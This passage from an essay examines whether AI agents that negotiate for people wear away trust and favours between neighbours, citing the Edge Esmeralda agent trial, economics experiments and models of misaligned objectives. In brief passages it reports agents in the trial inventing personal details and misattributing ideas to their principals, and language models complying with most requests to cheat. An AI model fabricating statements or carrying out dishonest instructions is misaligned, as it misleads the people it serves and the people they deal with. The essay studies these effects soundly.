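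She cannot tell the three apart, so she may learn as little about her neighbours' goodwill as people learn from a partner who keeps a binding contract. Krier also says that "verified" emergencies would pass free, so she might have to prove that she was in labour. Neighbours who made way for her without asking for proof would have shown more trust.

Some of this loss is trivial. Drivers already make way for ambulances because the law requires it, and few people would want to rely on kindness instead. The loss matters more between people who will meet again. If a neighbour gives up her parking space for a visitor with a broken leg, the visitor may thank her and remember it. If their agents arrange the swap in the background, neither may ever know about it. Her agent could instead tell her about the visitor and let her offer the space herself, which would take her a few seconds.

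### Effort as information

Krier treats transaction costs as waste. In the comments at the Cosmos Institute, which published his essay, one reader replied that some of these costs are useful because the effort of overcoming them reveals what people really want or can do.

Suppose ten neighbours can hear a party. Five have a baby or an early shift and would pay $20 for quiet, while the other five would pay $2. Each would pay about $5 to avoid the trouble and embarrassment of complaining in person, so only the first five complain. The host can infer that anyone at the door has a good reason. If an AI agent can complain for them without that trouble or embarrassment, all ten complain, and the host can no longer tell which complaints are serious.

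A charge of $5 for each complaint would separate the two groups again, provided that $5 meant about the same to everyone. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to use such remedies, for example by charging people to post. But a charge shows only how much somebody wants quiet. A visit also shows that she was willing to deal with the host in person, and it lets him apologise. Similarly, a handwritten apology means something partly because the writer had to think about what she had done, which an equally burdensome payment would not show.

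Effort can also convey the wrong thing. The neighbour who stays in bed may be silent because she is shy, disabled or afraid of the host, not because she is comfortable. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who wants to know about maternity leave but worries that asking will count against her. If every applicant's agent asked every permitted question and passed on only the relevant answers, she could learn about the leave without revealing anything she wanted to keep private.

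Treating all transaction costs alike is therefore a mistake. The effort of comparing forty insurance policies conveys nothing useful to anyone, but the effort of visiting a sick friend is a large part of what the visit means to her.

### Delegated judgment and expressed goodwill

The Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds technologists interested in philosophy, has since raised a different worry in *The Division of Judgment* (2026). The piece, adapted from a speech for the 250th anniversary of *The Wealth of Nations*, recalls Adam Smith's fear that a labourer who spent his life on a few simple operations would have no occasion to use his understanding. People who leave their decisions to AI agents might lose their judgment in the same way. A mother who asks an agent once what to teach her child loses little, but if she asks every day, she may eventually have no view of her own. The agent's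 answers might be better than hers, but she would still lose something, because part of a good life is leading it oneself.

Krier's agents would often infer what people want, whereas the price system left people to decide that themselves. Before a resident can name a price for quiet on a Sunday, someone has to judge how much the noise matters to her, whether the neighbour making it has been patient with her, and whether it is worth a quarrel. If the agent makes these judgments, she may get the right price without ever forming an opinion about her neighbour. This objection would stand even if no experiment had found that payments crowd out goodwill.

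Its force depends on what people would otherwise do. Krier told Benzell and Fradkin that he would like an agent to follow his local council for him, because he doesn't go to the meetings anyway. He wouldn't be giving up any judgment he now exercises. But people exercise judgment over chores and noise almost daily.

The same Cosmos Institute essay also has the best reply to the worry that bargaining agents would make life colder. It imagines a coffee grower who, after a poor harvest, writes a note instead of posting a price. He wants his regular customers to have first refusal, and he would accept less from buyers he trusts. He can't express any of this in a price, and ten strangers could not easily coordinate by reading ten such notes. AI agents could read them all and make offers that took account of loyalty and trust. The essay argues that in the past only large firms, frequent customers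 and old friends could deal with each other in this way.

Among neighbours, this means an agent need not demand something in return for every concession. It could give way to the woman who looked after its principal's child in the spring, ask for nothing, and pass on a message of thanks. If the principal meant it, the agent would be conveying real goodwill, as a letter does. It might even help someone who is too shy to say such things in person.

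However, once agents can write warm messages without any effort from the sender, recipients can learn less from warmth, just as employers can now learn less from a tailored cover letter. A discount for friends is also still a price, and it shows each friend how much she is valued compared with the others. The old arrangement worked partly because nobody kept an exact count of favors, which an agent would do if it reliably remembered who had helped whom and adjusted its offers to match.

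### Replies to the crowding-out objection

Krier's essay responds to objections about inequality, holdouts, computing costs and catastrophic risks. It does not discuss whether paying for considerate behavior would make people less considerate.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Coasean Compression* makes a related criticism of markets in general. Customers at a neighbourhood pub pay for beer but come for the familiar faces, which no contract covers because they are hard to specify or verify and depend on who else turns up. In a small place, reputation and disapproving looks protect the atmosphere. A large chain with changing staff and anonymous customers lacks that protection, and it can undercut the pub by providing only the beer. The institute's follow-up essay, *Baumol's Sawdust*, adds that software versions of a human service keep getting cheaper by comparison, which presses providers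 of the human version to dilute it or serve only the rich. In both essays, competition drives out the unpriced good even if nobody's motives change.

Krier comes closest to an answer in the interview. Seth Benzell asked whether constant small bargains might damage social legitimacy, and Krier himself brought up Michael Sandel's criticism of markets. He agreed that reciprocity, being a good neighbour and civic participation are worth preserving, and said he had never wanted to make every part of life a transaction. He said people would choose where to use agents, and society would develop "the right norms" about where they were acceptable. He expected the result to be messy, and thought an agent might be well suited to telling a colleague that he smells.

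This accepts that there is something to protect, which neither ARIA's thesis nor Shahidi and colleagues' chapter does. But it relies on social norms to limit a tool that might weaken social norms. Such limits sometimes hold. Most people know not to pay their friends for dinner, although payment apps have made it easy. In Haifa, by contrast, the norm of punctuality did not recover in the weeks after the fine ended.

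Krier's appeal to individual choice is weaker, because one household alone cannot keep up a practice of neighbours asking and helping each other. Even if it keeps its own agent out of these matters, some neighbours' agents will still answer a request for quiet with a price.

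## The Agent Village trial and experiments with AI go-betweens

Krier expected people to work out for themselves where AI agents belong. In June 2026, a temporary community in California ran a trial that gave its members agents. The trial led to many introductions and some instructive mishaps, but it produced little evidence about trust. Controlled experiments have measured trust more directly, and in several of them people treated one another worse when an AI system decided, advised or supervised.

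### A village with 239 agents

Edge Esmeralda is a month-long "popup village" in Healdsburg, where people from technology, science, art and policy attend talks, share meals and start projects. Its organizer, Edge City, ran the trial with Cosmos Institute, which had published Krier's essay. The institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* lists that essay among the trial's inspirations.

The Healdsburg trial involved real people, who faced the consequences of whatever their agents arranged. Researchers more often study such communities by simulating the people too, which is cheap but unreliable. A Chinese press account of the trial, Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), mentions a review of 576 simulations in which the models could identify the purpose of the research about 65 per cent of the time.

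Anyone staying for several days could claim an agent, and the trial had 239 agents in the end. People messaged their agents on Telegram. An agent could read the village calendar, sign its user up for events, search shared records and deal with other agents. According to Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, participants sent 4,866 recorded messages, or about 20 per agent. At first they mostly asked practical questions, such as where dinner was or which talks would suit them.

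### How the agents arranged introductions

The agents also looked for people their principals might want to meet. Participants shared 505 wishes with them, many of which they might never have announced in public. Somebody might, for example, be half-hoping to find a business partner, a spouse or advice on moving house. About 4 per cent of the wishes concerned sensitive matters such as grief. Others were more mundane, such as selling a spare bottle of milk or finding a home for an 85-pound dog.

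Index Network, a partner in the trial, matched these wishes with people's profiles, and the two agents then negotiated. Either agent could explain why a meeting would be worthwhile, ask a question, demand evidence for a claim, suggest a better reason to meet, or refuse. If both agents were satisfied, the people they represented could see the suggestion and decide for themselves whether to meet.

Index Network found 9,688 possible connections and showed people 572 of them, about one in seventeen. People accepted 147 of these, roughly a quarter, and started chatting. The agents held 11,593 negotiations, 82 per cent of which ended within two exchanges. For successful introductions, the agents typically took 4.9 seconds to agree, while both people typically took 20 hours to accept after the match was found. About twenty residents wrote their own rules for how their agents should negotiate, without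 anyone suggesting it.

One participant walked up to another and said, "Hey, my Hermes said I should talk to you." Hermes was the software behind most of the agents. Two others, standing next to each other in a dinner queue, realized that their agents had already told them about each other. Index Network classified 67 per cent of the connections people sought as crossing backgrounds or social circles.

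In these cases the agents searched and left the conversation to the people, like an agent that handles only the messages about Thursday's babysitting. Agents also helped with a trip to the coast that needed shared cars. One participant mentioned the idea to an agent, which passed it on to others, and someone who heard about it that way set up a group. The bottle of milk is a less comfortable example. Selling it through an agent avoids waste if the owner would otherwise have poured it away, but she might have given it to whoever was in the kitchen.

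### Agents that spent a community fund

Residents could also let AI personas, called Sims, decide how to spend $10,000 of the village's money. According to Edge City's *What Can My Agent Do?*, residents created 82 Sims, each through a five-minute interview. The Sims considered 35 proposals over ten rounds. In each round, every participating Sim explained its judgments and estimated how much additional good each proposal would do at different levels of funding. An optimizer then combined the estimates to allocate that round's $1,000. The money went to projects and purchases including filament for 3D printers, a sauna, a trauma-imaging study and a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets.

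Nobody asked the principals to confirm the final allocation before the system recorded it. One owner said that the Sim "did vote pretty much how I would have." Another was fond of hers, which she called "snarky and hard-nosed", but corrected one of its votes. Two comments are weak evidence about 82 Sims, and a five-minute interview gives a Sim little information. Elsewhere in the trial, agents invented personal details and credited their principals with ideas they had never had. An early tester had no idea where the information in one agent's "interesting summary about me" came from.

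Even a perfectly accurate Sim would change how residents take part in decisions. Cosmos Institute concedes that people may be better represented while reading fewer proposals, hearing fewer objections and taking less responsibility for the outcome. Residents who argue about a sauna in person also learn who would use it and who is willing to give way.

### Exhausted credits and crowded schedules

The agents shared a supply of credits that paid for the language models they ran on, and they used it up. Each agent had a reason to do whatever helped its principal but no reason to leave credits for the others. This is the same kind of externality as in the tea-shop model.

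People also ran short of time. After a single talk in the opening week, four or five people messaged Ivan Vendrov, one of the trial's leaders, asking to meet, and arranging the meetings became a burden. Residents were already meeting more interesting people than they had time for, so the agents probably added to this problem more than they caused it. The Index Network team still concluded that it would have to deal with too many opportunities.

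To see how the problem could grow, suppose every agent arranges one hour-long meeting a day that its principal would gladly attend. The average person then spends two hours a day in these meetings, one arranged by her own agent and one by somebody else's. Each agent is right that its principal can spare an hour, but the meetings take two. In Healdsburg people could at least decline, and they declined or ignored about three quarters of the suggestions they saw.

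### Predictions and results

Before the village opened, Edge Esmeralda (2026) published five predictions "so we can be wrong in public." The table compares them with what the organizers later reported.

| Prediction | Reported result |
|---|---|
| People with active agents will make more new acquaintances than people with dormant agents | 147 accepted introductions, but no comparison of the two groups |
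| Agents will quickly form conventions, which will differ between parts of the village | 469 forum posts and a draft constitution, but no study of conventions |
| Agents will bargain over time slots, venues and support, and some will do things their principals would not approve | Negotiated introductions and invented statements, but no trades over time slots or venues |
| People will delegate operations sooner than relationships | Practical requests came first, but many people also sought introductions |
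| Agents will broaden participation in decisions more than they deepen it | 82 Sims, but no figure for participation without them |

The organizers expected people to hand calendars and logistics to agents within days, and introductions and event sign-ups "slowly or not at all." People did start with practical matters, but the organizers seem to have overestimated their reluctance to hand over the rest. At the first public workshop, an agent signed one of the organizers up for a talk, and within four weeks participants had shared 505 wishes with their agents. Huxiu reports that about 35 of these concerned dating.

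However, people left only the search and the first approach to their agents. They decided for themselves whether to talk, and did the talking. The trial's design encouraged even this much delegation, because every agent came with the introduction system installed and the setup process asked questions meant to draw out people's wishes. In an ordinary neighbourhood without such a system, people might hold back more.

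The participants were far from typical, since they had chosen to spend days or weeks at an event full of people who build technology, and the organizers had offered free tickets to people in their own network. The organizers also favoured the idea and wrote up the results themselves, though they were frank about several failures. The trial had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many of the 147 pairs would have met anyway. An acceptance meant only that two people had started chatting. The organizers next want to study, among other questions, whether such introductions lead to useful relationships.

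Better evidence may still come. The plan included surveys at the start and end, an anonymized dataset and research report by September 2026, and a paper to be submitted by October. As of early December, none of these appears to be public.

Even with that data, the trial could show little about whether agents wear away existing practices, because most residents were newcomers who had come to meet people and had no long-standing favours to lose. A more direct test would offer agents to randomly chosen streets where neighbours already help one another, and ask a year later which neighbours still mind each other's children.

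### When an AI system decides for somebody else

Unlike an agent that only introduces two people, one that bargains or decides for one of them stays between them, and this may change how they treat each other. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues tested this in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), in which 2,905 people played five short online games for money. In some cases ChatGPT made the partner's decision, but the partner still received the winnings.

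Many participants had to say what they would do if their partner decided in person and if ChatGPT decided. Their average answers were as follows.

| Decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for partner |
|---|---|---|
| Sends money that the partner could keep | 74% | 62% |
| Amount returned to a partner who sent money (out of 6) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperates when betrayal would pay better | 56% | 49% |
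| Cooperates when this pays best if the partner does too | 76% | 70% |
| Picks the most common of five options, to match the partner | 69% | 60% |
| Share of 10 units offered to the partner | 4.81 | 4.53 |

The differences are modest but all in the same direction. People were less trusting and less generous towards another person because a machine was deciding for that person. They expected less kindness from ChatGPT and said they cared less about equality when it was deciding. They treated partners who had chosen to delegate about as kindly as partners whose decisions had been randomly assigned to the computer, so they don't seem to have been punishing delegation.

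Their caution was sometimes a mistake. In the game where mutual cooperation paid best, ChatGPT always cooperated, so anyone who refused earned 5 units instead of 8. But in the trust game it was not very trustworthy, so people had good reason to send it less.

A separate group didn't know whether the partner or ChatGPT was deciding. They behaved as if they were dealing with a person, although they expected many partners to delegate. Participants also delegated 41 per cent of decisions when they could do it secretly and 38 per cent when the other side would know. People who are open about using an agent may therefore get worse treatment than people who hide it.

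For Krier's neighbours, this would mean that the drummer is less considerate when the mother's agent asks for quiet than when the mother asks directly. But Dvorak and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT from early 2023, and their participants never saw how a game turned out. Letting some participants personalize ChatGPT made no difference, but they did so by answering just seven questions, such as whether they preferred truth or harmony. This is weak evidence about an agent that has worked for someone for years and whose habits the neighbours know.

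### When other people might be using AI

Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, studied a weaker form of AI involvement, in which people make their own decisions but may ask an AI system for advice. Their experiment at the University of Bonn compared two sets of participants, neither of which could use AI. The researchers told 81 participants that the rest of their group could not use it either, and told 80 others that some members of their group might.

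In one game, each of four players had 20 tokens and could put any number into a shared fund. Each token in the fund paid 0.4 to every player, so giving helped the group but cost the giver. Average contributions fell by 22 per cent, from 9.5 tokens when nobody could use AI to 7.4 when other players might be using it. In another game, everyone's earnings depended on whoever made the least effort. Effort also fell there, by 18 per cent, from 12.6 hours to 10.4, although Atella-Suri and Kube had expected it to rise because good advice would lead everyone to choose a high level.

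Participants also felt less close to group members who might be using AI. In the game with the shared fund, they expected others to consider a smaller contribution appropriate. This suggests that the possibility of AI advice weakened the perceived norm, much as the Haifa fine may have done. The share of people who gave more when others gave more did not fall, though these people responded somewhat less strongly to others' generosity.

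Their suspicion was right about ChatGPT 5.3 Instant and largely wrong about Gemini 3 Fast, both popular systems. When Atella-Suri and Kube put the shared-fund problem to ChatGPT 100 times, it recommended giving nothing 95 times. Gemini recommended giving everything in 54 cases and nothing in 43. Someone who knows only that a neighbour has an AI agent therefore knows little about what it will advise.

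The Bonn result seems to conflict with Dvorak and colleagues' finding that uncertainty about AI did no harm, possibly because the Bonn participants could not use AI themselves and may have felt at a disadvantage, whereas everyone in the other experiment took a turn with ChatGPT's support. The Bonn result could also be due to chance. The groups were small, and a simple two-sided comparison of the published averages gives p-values of about 0.07 for the shared fund and 0.05 for effort.

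People will even pay to penalize those who rely on AI. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, had people count small pictures in a grid for a bonus of £1. Some of them could use answers from a language model. Then 491 other people could spend up to 40 pence of their own money to destroy those bonuses, at a penny for every five pence destroyed, with nothing to gain by it. On average, they destroyed 36 per cent of the bonus of someone who had used the model for every task, and they destroyed more when someone had used it for more tasks.

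People will probably destroy more money in an experiment that invites them to do so than they would in ordinary life, but that can't explain why heavy users lost more than light users. Participants also destroyed more when someone said she had not used the model than when the record showed she hadn't. If people don't believe each other's denials, someone who writes a heartfelt apology without AI may get little credit for it.

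### Delegation and dishonesty

Some wariness of other people's agents may be justified. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so that they could earn more by lying. About 95 per cent of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Others gave the job to a simple program, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

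- About 75 per cent were honest when they had to write out what the program should report for each roll.
- About half were honest when they chose example data for it to learn from.
- About 15 per cent were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

To cheat, people writing the rules had to spell out a lie, but people using the dial could ask for profit and leave the lying to the program. The lowest figure may exaggerate this effect, because only the setting at the accuracy end counted as honest, and some people who chose a middle setting may not have thought of it as cheating.

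In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human helper or a language model. They asked humans and models to cheat about equally often in a die-roll task, and asked models slightly more often in a task about declaring income for tax. The human helpers often refused, although this cost them money, and carried out 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for the most extreme cheating. Language models carried out about 60 per cent of these requests in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die-roll task.

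The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Neither task involved bargaining with another person, so the experiments did not measure trust. But they identify a safeguard that human go-betweens provide. A friend who carries a message between quarrelling neighbours can refuse to pass on a lie, and both neighbours know it. An AI agent provides the same safeguard only if it is built to refuse and the person on the other side believes that it was.

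### Algorithmic managers and unpaid help

Software already supervises people at work as well as advising them. TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024) reports research by Armin Granulo and three colleagues on whether such supervision affects how people treat their co-workers. They hired about 1,000 online gig workers to write advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. An algorithm guided and evaluated one randomly chosen group, and a person did the same for the other. The researchers then asked all the workers for advice that might help others write slogans.

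The workers under the algorithm offered about 20 per cent less advice than the other group, and their advice was worse, but their slogans were about as good. An employer who measured only slogans would have concluded that the algorithm did no harm. As in the St. Gallen experiments on contracts, the effect appeared in help that was not part of the job.

When people read descriptions of workplaces, algorithms that evaluated workers' performance made them less willing to help, but algorithms that planned workers' schedules did not. The evaluation algorithms had this effect even when a human manager used them. In a survey of transport, distribution and logistics workers, the link between algorithmic management and unhelpfulness was weaker among those who regularly socialized with colleagues, though other differences in friendlier workplaces may explain this.

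Abel, Dawi and colleagues found a similar effect in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, where 1,491 American volunteers wrote fundraising messages for a charity that fights hunger. When an AI system evaluated the messages instead of a person, volunteers with little commitment to the work put in 11 to 14 per cent less effort. Under the simple model of crowding out, one would worry more about the most committed volunteers, since they have more goodwill to lose.

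People may also put up with worse treatment from a machine. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), 382 people did repeated tasks under human, AI or mixed management. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40 per cent, but workers were no less motivated and did not feel more unfairly treated, because they reacted less emotionally to its judgments. Anger at a stingy employer is one of the informal checks on employers. If an AI agent bargains hard for its principal, the other side may not get angry enough to object.

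### Asking an AI system instead of a colleague

Asking a colleague for help is asking a small favour, and many such questions now go to chatbots. In a global survey reported in FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*, 74 per cent of employees who regularly used AI said they asked chatbots questions they would once have asked a colleague. But in a survey of 1,068 Australian employees, 42 per cent still turned to a manager or colleague first, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?*.

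Some people regret the change even as they make it. Business Report's *When AI becomes your favorite coworker* quotes an engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, who liked working with people and found it "sad that I 'need' them less now." In Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI is my best friend in my work'*, researchers list several ways AI could damage relationships at work, including the loss of trust when people no longer need to ask one another for help. As with the tea shop, the loss could also affect people who never use AI, because fewer colleagues would ask them questions.

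Not all questions between colleagues are worth preserving, however. The Business Report article also describes workers who feel slightly annoyed when a colleague asks something that a quick search would answer. The University of Amsterdam's *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work*, which describes a study of more than 400 new employees, notes that asking for help can show willingness to learn but can also make a newcomer look incompetent. Asking a chatbot avoids that risk, but the newcomer may also miss the chance to get to know a more experienced colleague.

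AI also reduces the practical need for teammates. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, people working alone with AI on product ideas performed as well as two-person teams without it. A company could respond by breaking up teams or by giving them AI too.

Surveys that ask people to recall their habits cannot show whether AI reduces contact between colleagues overall, because someone who saves an hour by asking colleagues fewer routine questions may spend that hour at lunch with them. *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, a registered field experiment by researchers at Georgetown and Oxford, should provide better evidence. The experiment, due to run until February 2027, varies access to AI and whether people work alone or in teams, and will measure how they work with their peers.

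### Where AI improved cooperation

AI systems can also make groups more cooperative. People in Dvorak and colleagues' games treated ChatGPT worse than a human partner, but they often earned more on average when it took part, because it cooperated and made generous offers. The main exception was the game where partners had to pick the same option, because ChatGPT rarely picked the one that most people chose.

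Setting up an agent can also make its principal more cooperative. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a probable loss. Perhaps people who must choose a rule in advance think more about the whole group and are less tempted to hold back when someone else does. The dial in Köbis and colleagues' experiments had a very different effect, but participants in those experiments could earn more only by lying, whereas players in this game stood to gain by contributing together.

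AI can also mediate well. Edge Esmeralda cites research on Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a divided group might agree on. Across more than 5,700 participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators. In a 2026 study by Jobu Babin and Chauhan, which Atella-Suri and Kube summarize, advice from either people or AI led participants to contribute more to a shared fund, though the human advice worked better.

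These gains may depend on whether people know they are dealing with a bot. Atella-Suri and Kube also describe an experiment in which people played the same game repeatedly with either a person or a bot. The bots got more cooperation than human players did, but lost this advantage when participants learned they were bots. In another experiment, bots kept up cooperation with people over many rounds when both could send signals. Neighbours also deal with each other repeatedly, so they might come to trust an agent that behaves well. They would still have to decide how much of the credit its principal deserves.

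## How an efficiency objective treats a practice it does not count

An AI agent that is honest, polite and good at its job can still wear away a practice that people value, just because its objective leaves that practice out. The objective is the quantity its developers build or train it to increase. An invented example shows how this could happen and why a trial might miss it.

### A street that switches to agents

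Suppose a street has one task to arrange in each period, such as Thursday's childcare, and the task is worth 10 to its residents. Arranging it as a favour takes 3 off that value in effort and awkwardness, while having AI agents arrange it takes off 1. Each period of favours also adds one unit to the street's stock of trust, and a fifth of the stock fades every period as people forget or move away. If the favours continue, the stock settles at 5, where each period's gain equals its loss. Each unit of trust is worth 0.5 a period to the street.

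The agents' objective is the value of the task minus the cost of arranging it. On that measure favours score 7 and agents score 9, so an optimizer switches to agents. With trust included, favours are worth 7 + 5 × 0.5 = 9.5, more than the 9 that agents are worth once the trust has gone.

Trust declines gradually after the switch. In the *n*th period after it, the full value is 9 + 2.5 × 0.8ⁿ, which is above 9.5 at first because people on the street save effort while still benefiting from their old trust.

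| Periods since the switch | Trust | Score on the objective | Full value | Total gain so far, compared with favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5.00 | 7 | 9.50 | none |
| 1 | 4.00 | 9 | 11.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 9 | 10.02 | 3.90 |
| 7 | 1.05 | 9 | 9.52 | 4.40 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 9 | 9.42 | 4.32 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 9 | 9.03 | −0.12 |

The full value falls below 9.5 only in the eighth period, so a six-period pilot would look like a success even to a researcher who could put an exact value on trust. If she added up the gains and losses since the switch, she would find no net loss until the twentieth period. She would get an earlier warning by looking at trust itself, which drops from 5 to 4 immediately.

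The switch is a mistake if the trust created by a favour is worth more than the favour's extra cost. A favour costs 2 more than a booking through agents. It creates a unit of trust worth 0.5 in the first period, 0.4 in the next, then 0.32 and so on, which adds up to 2.5, so switching is a mistake. If the unit were worth 0.3 in the first period and lost value at the same rate, the total would be only 1.5 and the street would be right to switch. The two arrangements break even at a first-period value of 0.4.

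Switching would also be right if each booking through agents built more than a fifth as much trust as a favour does, perhaps by introducing neighbours who would not otherwise have met. If people value each period at less than about 94 per cent of the one before, they should switch even though they value trust at the full 0.5, because the loss comes so late.

### Values left out of the objective

Trust on the street eventually disappears, and a mathematical result suggests that this is typical. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The attributes all use limited resources, so beyond some point increasing one means reducing another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its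 lowest possible level. This is because the robot can slightly lower any omitted attribute still above that level and use the freed resources to raise one in its objective.

This need not be a disaster. In one of their examples, the designers of a content recommendation system care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. None of the four amounts can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Optimizing only revenue and engagement would raise those two to about 7.1 each and reduce the others to zero, for a total of about 14.

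Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when the damage has no limit. For any level of well-being, however low, optimization eventually pushes the person below it if two conditions hold:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. In mathematical terms, the possible states that give the person at least a certain utility form a compact set, whatever that level of utility is. This tends to hold when each attribute becomes less valuable, or harder to increase, the more of it there is.
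- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The street doesn't meet the second condition, because trust can't fall below zero and losing all of it means a loss of only 2.5 a period. The loss could be larger if neighbours came to actively distrust each other, which Lumineau distinguishes from a lack of trust.

The result also depends on the omitted attribute competing with those in the objective. But trust often helps people get things done. If the agents' contracts had gaps that only goodwill could fill, an optimizer would tend to preserve some trust, though only as much as produced a net gain in the objective.

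People in the model can also switch the robot off. If the robot leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, every gain on its objective is a real gain. People can also keep benefiting by repeatedly changing the objective to cover whatever matters most to them at the time, provided that the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than they can respond. But they have to know what is happening to the omitted attributes. In the street example, people who watched only their overall well-being would see no reason to change anything for seven periods.

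Designers might leave trust out of an AI system's objective for ordinary reasons. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare such an objective with an incomplete contract. Like people drafting a contract, designers can't foresee every situation, don't have time to deal with all those they can, and may be unable to measure some of what they care about. Errors in objectives are therefore "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable."

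When designers can measure only part of what they want, strengthening the incentive for that part may make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of teachers, who may spend less time on creative problem-solving if their pay depends on test scores. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued that a fixed salary might be better. Similarly, an agent that developers reward strongly for saving time may disrupt practices that an agent with a weaker incentive would have left alone.

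People manage with incomplete contracts because they fill the gaps with common sense. Suppose someone is hired to carry boxes across a room, and her contract doesn't mention the vase in her path. She walks around it because law, custom and her own conscience add an unwritten term against breaking things. A robot whose objective covers only the boxes knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems will need some way of consulting the same unwritten rules.

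Today's language models have learned many of these rules from human writing and would probably avoid breaking the vase. Trust between neighbors is harder to protect, because no single booking of a sitter visibly breaks anything. No law or custom treats hiring a sitter as wrong, and a considerate human secretary would have booked one too.

### Effects on other people

Even if developers solve this problem and each agent knows exactly how much its principal values trust, the street may still lose that trust. Suppose ten households each arrange one task a period. Each favour creates trust worth 2.5 in total, shared equally among the ten, so the household that arranges it gets 0.25. Its agent can save it 2 by skipping the favour and giving up that 0.25, which serves the household well. But when all ten agents do this, each household saves 2 and loses 2.5. This is the same kind of externality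 as the emptier tea shop.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that economists' main theorem about the efficiency of markets assumes that people can trade everything that affects them, including the side effects of other people's dealings. But households can't easily buy and sell their shares in a street's trust. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that whole societies can drift away from what people want even while every AI system in them pursues its own goal as intended.

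Krier could reply that easy bargaining would let the households' agents agree to keep the favours, since all ten households would be better off with them. But any household could then gain by quietly booking a sitter, so the agreement would need enforcing. A neighbour who helps because an agreement requires it reveals little about her goodwill, so her help might not build much trust.

The problem is smaller when the benefits of a favour stay with the people involved. In this example, an agent would choose the favour unprompted if its principal got more than four fifths of the resulting trust. That might be true of two close friends, but when people along a whole street are in the habit of asking for help and giving it, the benefits spread more widely.

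### Preferences that adapt

People may not object to losing something if they have come to care less about it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has described one way this happens, called value capture. A person with rich or half-formed values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number, and in Nguyen's words "the simplified version takes over" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, 2026).

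*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes two friends on a European holiday who refused to go to the opera because it wouldn't add enough steps to their Fitbits. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied a more consequential case, the rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, applicants often read about each school's mission, visited, and thought about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most wanted to get into the "best" school, as defined by the list.

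Capture can also change only how people apply their values, while the values they state stay the same. A parent might still say that she cares about her neighbours, but judge each month by her agent's report of bookings filled and minutes saved. Asking about her values would not reveal the change. Nguyen notes that captured people can be energetic and wholehearted, so she might not seem unhappy either.

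Nguyen's objection to value capture is that people live better when they adjust their values to their own experience. Nguyen was miserable when trying to climb ever harder rocks, and much happier after deciding to look for elegant climbs instead. People can't adjust an institution's metric like this, because it has to mean the same thing to everyone. Nguyen doesn't object to people getting values from outside, since everyone does, and is undecided about whether value capture violates autonomy.

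This argument has limits. Someone who uses a step count as a tool and regularly asks whether it is doing her any good has not been captured. Nguyen also accepts that a crude shared target may be worth its drawbacks for large collective projects such as vaccination. A personal agent that learned a user's preferences in detail would be much less standardized than a Fitbit. But if it learned them from her recent choices, it would also learn any change in her values that it had helped to cause.

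Even groups that set their own targets can leave out something they value. Nguyen's colleagues in the humanities wanted their university to hire more creative people, but asked for more posts and a more diverse faculty because they could count those. Neighbours who tried to write trust into an agent's objective might have the same difficulty.

A small change in values could hide the street's loss. Suppose that after the switch, the value people place on a unit of trust falls by 2 per cent a period, and that in each period a researcher asks them to compare life with agents to the life they would have had with favours. Judged by their values at the time, they are better off with agents in every period, by at least 0.17, even though they are worse off from the eighth period on by the values they started with.

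It isn't obvious which values to measure loss by. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical model of someone who relies on an AI system's advice, uses the person's initial values and leaves changes in those values for future work. This makes any loss visible, but it would also count welcome changes in values as losses. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. Some people on the street may have valued favours only because they had never been able to refuse them.

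A change of values is more convincing when people remember both arrangements and could still return to the old one. After a generation of using agents, few people on the street could make that comparison. Their values also might not change at all. The Haifa parents who kept coming late after the fine ended may not have changed theirs.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues fear that such changes could together do much more harm than the loss of a few practices. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens, which suggests how much this dependence matters.

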